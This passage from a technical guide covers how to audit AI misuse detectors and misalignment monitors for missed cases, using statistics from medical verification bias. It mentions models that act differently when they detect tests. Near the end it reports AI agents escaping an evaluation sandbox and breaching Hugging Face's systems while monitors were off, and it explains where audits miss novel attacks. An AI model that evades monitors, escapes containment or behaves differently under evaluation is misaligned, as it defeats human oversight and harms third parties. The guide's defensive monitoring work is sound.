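Once the threshold is set, the daily number of alarms can give early warning of changes in the traffic. If a detector usually raises 150 alarms a day and they are independent, the count will rarely fall outside 126 to 174 by chance. Real counts vary more, for example with the day of the week or a product launch, so the developer should base the range on past counts. A day with 300 alarms could mean that the traffic has changed or that someone is attacking the service, and reviewers can tell which by reading a random sample of the alarms.

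Some teams may prefer to drop the threshold and review the 200 highest-scoring conversations each day. This keeps the workload constant even if the scores drift. It works only for review after the fact, since nobody knows which conversations will be in the top 200 until the day is over. The fixed limit is also a problem when attacks surge, because on a day with 1,000 attacks reviewers would read at most 200 of them.

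## Measuring missed cases after deployment

Once a detector is running, reviewers usually read only the conversations that raise an alarm. If they read all 10,094 daily alarms in the running example, they would find 95 harmful conversations and could calculate a precision of 0.94%. They would find the same 95 whether the detector had missed five harmful conversations or 5,000, so they can't learn from the alarms alone whether sensitivity is 95% or 2%. To measure sensitivity, someone also has to examine conversations that raised no alarm.

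### What a review of alarms can show

Snowflake, a cloud data company, has published an account of reviewing alarms on internal agent activity. Its detector looks for people using agents to do something offensive or unauthorised. It uses the record of each session, including messages, tool calls and their results, but not activations.

Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions, comparing the original request with the agent's actions, the evidence of authorisation and the outcome. They confirmed 21 detections, listed 2 more as candidates and marked 26 as needing more context. The other 561 were authorised engineering and security work. Precision was 3.4%, or 8% if all 28 undecided sessions were real detections.

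Most of the false alarms were hard controls, such as defensive security reviews and permission checks. Snowflake found that knowing how an action was carried out, or how confident the model was, could not replace knowing the context. Anyone checking unflagged sessions would therefore also need evidence of who had authorised what.

Snowflake says these results do not measure accuracy in production, partly because the detector selected the sessions. Snowflake reports no review of unflagged sessions, so its figures cannot be used to estimate sensitivity.

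### Verification bias

Reviewers need to read some unflagged conversations, but a simple count of what they find will still be misleading if they read a larger share of the flagged ones. Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises when a test result affects who receives the definitive examination. For example, doctors recommend a prostate biopsy mainly to men whose blood test is above a certain level, so they seldom learn which of the other men have cancer.

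*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients scanned for cancer. Most patients with an abnormal scan have a biopsy, but only a tenth of the others do.

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
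| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Of the 55 patients with confirmed cancer, 50 had an abnormal scan, which suggests a sensitivity of 91%. But only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans were biopsied. Five of those 40 had cancer, which implies about 50 cancers among all 400. The same scaling gives about 67 cancers among all patients with abnormal scans, so the corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%. The correction also raises specificity from 58% to 91%.

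Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983. For a detector, let N₁ be the number of flagged conversations and r₁ the share of reviewed flagged conversations that are harmful. N₀ and r₀ are the same quantities for unflagged conversations:

corrected sensitivity = N₁r₁ / (N₁r₁ + N₀r₀)

The correction assumes that, within each group, the conversations reviewers read are representative of those they don't. A random sample satisfies this assumption, but a sample of unflagged conversations that users complained about would not, because it would probably contain far more harm than the rest.

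Precision is easier to measure. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that predictive values remain unbiased when the test result alone determines who gets verified, but not when other information about the patient also affects that decision. If reviewers read the most suspicious-looking alarms first and run out of time, they will overestimate precision.

Researchers have often overlooked this bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals and another that found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

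### An audit of one million conversations

Suppose a detector flags 10,000 out of a million conversations. Reviewers read a random 1,000 of the flagged conversations and find 9 harmful ones, which implies about 90 among all 10,000. They also read a random 10,000 of the 990,000 unflagged conversations and find no harmful ones.

The estimated sensitivity is 100%, with or without the correction, because r₀ is zero. But by the rule of three, a rate of up to 3 in 10,000 is still consistent with finding no harmful conversations in a sample of 10,000. That would mean up to about 297 missed cases among the 990,000. If the figure of 90 is exact, sensitivity could be as low as 90/(90 + 297), or 23%. The 90 is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for 9 in 1,000 gives a range of 41 to 170 harmful conversations.

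If the reviewers had found one harmful conversation among the 10,000, it would have represented 99 missed cases. The estimated sensitivity would have been 9/10, or 90%, without correction and 90/189, or 48%, with it. If the detector had missed only five cases, its true sensitivity would have been 95%, but the corrected estimate would have had about a 95% chance of being 100% and a 5% chance of being near 48%. An audit of this size therefore can't produce an estimate close to the true sensitivity.

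Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in their example. The corrected sensitivity would be 100% if none of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, but 87% if one did. They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% received the definitive examination. The correction removed nearly all of the average bias, but with a true AUC of 0.75, the middle 95% of corrected estimates still ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. A study of 100 people who all received the examination would be about as precise.

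Reviewers would have to read about 24% of the unflagged conversations and find no harm to show with 95% confidence that the detector missed no more than 10 cases, and so had a sensitivity of at least 90%. If the detector had missed 11 cases, the chance that the sample would contain none of them would be 0.76¹¹, or 4.9%. Reading these 238,000 conversations at five minutes each would take nearly 2,500 eight-hour shifts.

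Teams can spread the review over time. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged conversations a month for a year and found none harmful, the limit would fall to about 25 missed cases per million conversations, and sensitivity would be at least 78%, again taking the 90 as exact. The reading would take about 100 shifts a month. Teams can pool the results only if the model, detector and traffic stay much the same, which is unlikely over a year.

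Reviewers' mistakes also matter more here than for alarms. If a reviewer wrongly marks one of the 10,000 unflagged conversations as harmful, the estimate of missed cases rises by 99. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss.

### Sampling more heavily at high scores

If a detector works at all, the harmful conversations it missed are more likely to have scored just below the threshold than near the bottom. Reviewers can find more of them by reading a larger share of the higher-scoring unflagged conversations than of the lower-scoring ones. To keep the estimate of missed cases unbiased, the developer weights each harmful conversation found by the inverse of its chance of selection. If reviewers read half the conversations in a band of scores, each harmful one they find there counts as two.

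In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of weight for a survey in which 19 of 244 pregnant participants declined an HIV test. The researchers had to estimate each participant's chance of taking the test from characteristics such as age and education. A developer who draws the audit sample by computer knows each item's chance of selection exactly, provided the system records it.

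The next table divides the 990,000 unflagged conversations into three bands and splits the same 10,000 reviews among them. The last column gives the actual number of missed cases, which the developer doesn't know.

| Score | Conversations | Reviews | Weight | Missed cases present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 50 |
| Middle | 80,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 9 |
| Low | 900,000 | 3,000 | 300 | 1 |

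The variance of the estimated number of missed cases is approximately the sum of (weight − 1) over the cases present. Here it is 50 × 1 + 9 × 39 + 1 × 299 = 700, so the standard error is about 26. In a simple random sample of 10,000, every case would have a weight of 99, and the standard error would be √(60 × 98), or 77. Reviewers would need to read about 78,000 randomly chosen conversations to match the weighted sample's standard error.

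A typical audit would find about 25 cases in the top band and none elsewhere. The developer would estimate 50 missed cases and a sensitivity of 64%, close to the true 60%.

This gain depends on low-scoring harmful conversations being rare, and the audit provides little evidence that they are. Finding no harm in 3,000 low-scoring conversations still allows for up to about 900 missed cases in that band, whereas the simple random sample gave an upper limit of 297 missed cases for the whole unflagged group. The weighted audit gives a better estimate if the detector ranks conversations well, but it offers less protection when the ranking is poor.

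The ranking is most likely to fail on kinds of harm that were missing from the training data. If a new attack produced 60 harmful conversations with low scores, the weighted audit would have an 82% chance of missing all of them, compared with about 54% for a simple random sample. If the weighted audit missed them all, its estimate of sensitivity would stay the same, although the true sensitivity would have fallen from 60% to 43%.

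Every unflagged conversation should therefore have some chance of review, however low its score. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar approach to monitoring the company's agents. Activation probes screen the agents' activity first, and a random share of what the probes don't flag also goes to further review.

Developers can also search for missed cases without sampling at random. For example, OpenAI's LASER combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out data that is especially useful for safety evaluation. Harmful conversations found this way can improve the next detector, but developers can't use them to estimate how many others remain unless they know each conversation's chance of being selected.

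### A second detector

Another way to find missed cases is to run a different detector on the same traffic. Suppose reviewers confirm 60 harmful conversations among a text monitor's alarms, and a probe had flagged 45 of them. The probe's estimated sensitivity is 45/60, or 75%, with a 95% interval of 62% to 85%. If the probe's alarms contained 90 harmful conversations, the total would be about 90/0.75 = 120, so the probe missed about 30. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations by marking and releasing one group of animals, then counting how many animals in a second catch are marked.

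The interval is much narrower than the random audit's range of 23% to 100%, because it is based on 60 harmful cases instead of none. But the calculation assumes that the probe is equally likely to catch a harmful conversation whether or not the text monitor found it. This is often false, because some harmful conversations are easy for both detectors to catch and others are hard for both.

For example, suppose there are 100 blatant attacks and 100 subtle ones. A text monitor and a probe each catch 90% of the blatant attacks and 10% of the subtle ones, and their errors are independent within each kind. The text monitor finds 100 attacks, and the probe also finds 82 of them (81 blatant and 1 subtle). The probe's sensitivity would appear to be 82%, but it is 50%. Calculating sensitivity separately for each kind would solve the problem, if reviewers could tell the two kinds apart and had enough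 subtle cases to count.

The estimate of the probe's sensitivity can also be too low if the text monitor mainly catches attacks that the probe tends to miss. It is more likely to be too high, because detectors trained on the same labelled cases probably miss many of the same attacks.

Even with a second detector, evaluators still need to sample conversations that neither detector flags. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends Begg and Greenes' correction to three screening tests. The correction uses the people who received the definitive examination to estimate how many of the others have the condition. Applying it to detectors would still require a random sample of the conversations that none of them flagged.

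### Planted test cases

A developer can also send known harmful cases through the live system and count how many the detector flags. If it flags 93 of 100 planted cases, the 95% interval for sensitivity is 86% to 97%. The test takes little work because nobody has to search for harmful cases. It can also reveal faults in the system around the detector, such as a change in message format that stops the probe from reading part of a conversation.

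Estimating sensitivity from planted cases assumes that they are as easy to detect as real ones. Planted cases usually represent kinds of harm the developer already knows about, so they may overstate sensitivity, as the original test set did. Planting more of them would narrow the interval around the estimate without correcting this bias.

A model may also behave differently when a case looks artificial. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI warns that newer models are getting better at spotting synthetic data and inconsistent tool responses. In a recent OpenAI study, models with high rates of "metagaming" respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Developers therefore can't assume that artificial cases make a model look safer than it is, because they may also make it look less safe.

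Replaying a recorded incident avoids some of these problems because the behaviour was real. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated cybersecurity evaluation and later broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour with strengthened monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the real breach of Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had strengthened the monitors after the incident, so this result is weak evidence of how they would perform on a new one.

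According to Diario TI's Spanish-language news report *OpenAI*, the original incident began in evaluations for which OpenAI had not turned on its misalignment monitors. Better probes would not have helped there. To measure what share of all harmful activity raises an alarm, a developer has to include activity that no detector covers. If a detector with 95% sensitivity covers only 80% of harmful conversations, it catches 76% of the total.

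### Estimating prevalence from the alarm rate

Developers may also want to estimate how common harmful conversations are without reading any. Every alarm comes from either a harmful case or a control. If p is the prevalence, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, the share of conversations that raise an alarm is:

a = s × p + f × (1 − p) = f + p × (s − f)

Subtracting f and dividing by (s − f) gives the estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

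p = (a − f) / (s − f)

In the running example, a is 1.0094%, f is 1% and s is 95%, so p = 0.0094%/94%, or 0.01%. This estimate is correct, but it depends on knowing f almost exactly. The table shows the result when the developer's specificity figure is off by 0.1 percentage points.

| Assumed specificity | Estimated harmful conversations per million |
|---|---|
| 99.1% | 1,163 |
| 99.0% (correct) | 100 |
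| 98.9% | −965 |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in the assumed false-alarm rate shifts the estimate by more than ten times the true value, and can make the estimate negative. Such errors are easy to make. The jailbreak detectors in the previous section had false-alarm rates several percentage points above their targets when the prompts came from a different source.

Measuring the false-alarm rate f more precisely is impractical because the developer would need about 4.5 million correctly labelled controls to reduce its contribution to the standard error to half the true prevalence. If f were 0.01% instead of 1%, about 44,000 would be enough.

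One day's estimate would be unreliable even if f were known exactly. If false alarms are independent, their daily number varies by chance by about 100 in either direction, which is as large as the 95 true alarms that the calculation has to isolate.

The HIV survey shows that the problem isn't limited to very rare conditions. Of the 225 participants who took the rapid test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. Edwards and colleagues used the test's sensitivity and specificity from a validation study to estimate a true prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The validation study had only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. A second false positive would have made the estimated prevalence about −1%.

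The method used to compute the interval also matters. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's original interval performs poorly because it relies on a bell-curve approximation. The other standard intervals in that comparison treat sensitivity and specificity as known. Edwards and colleagues describe a bootstrap that resamples both the main data and the validation data, so the interval reflects uncertainty in the observed rate, sensitivity and specificity.

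When reviewers have read a random sample of alarms, the developer can avoid specificity altogether. The alarm rate multiplied by precision gives the rate of true alarms, and dividing by sensitivity gives prevalence:

p = a × precision / s

In the audit, reviewers estimated that a million conversations produced 90 true alarms. That would mean about 95 harmful conversations if sensitivity were 95%, and about 106 if it were 85%. An error of ten percentage points in sensitivity therefore matters far less than an error of 0.1 points in specificity did in the Rogan–Gladen calculation. But the random audit showed only that sensitivity was between 23% and 100%, so the million conversations could have contained from 90 to 387 harmful ones.
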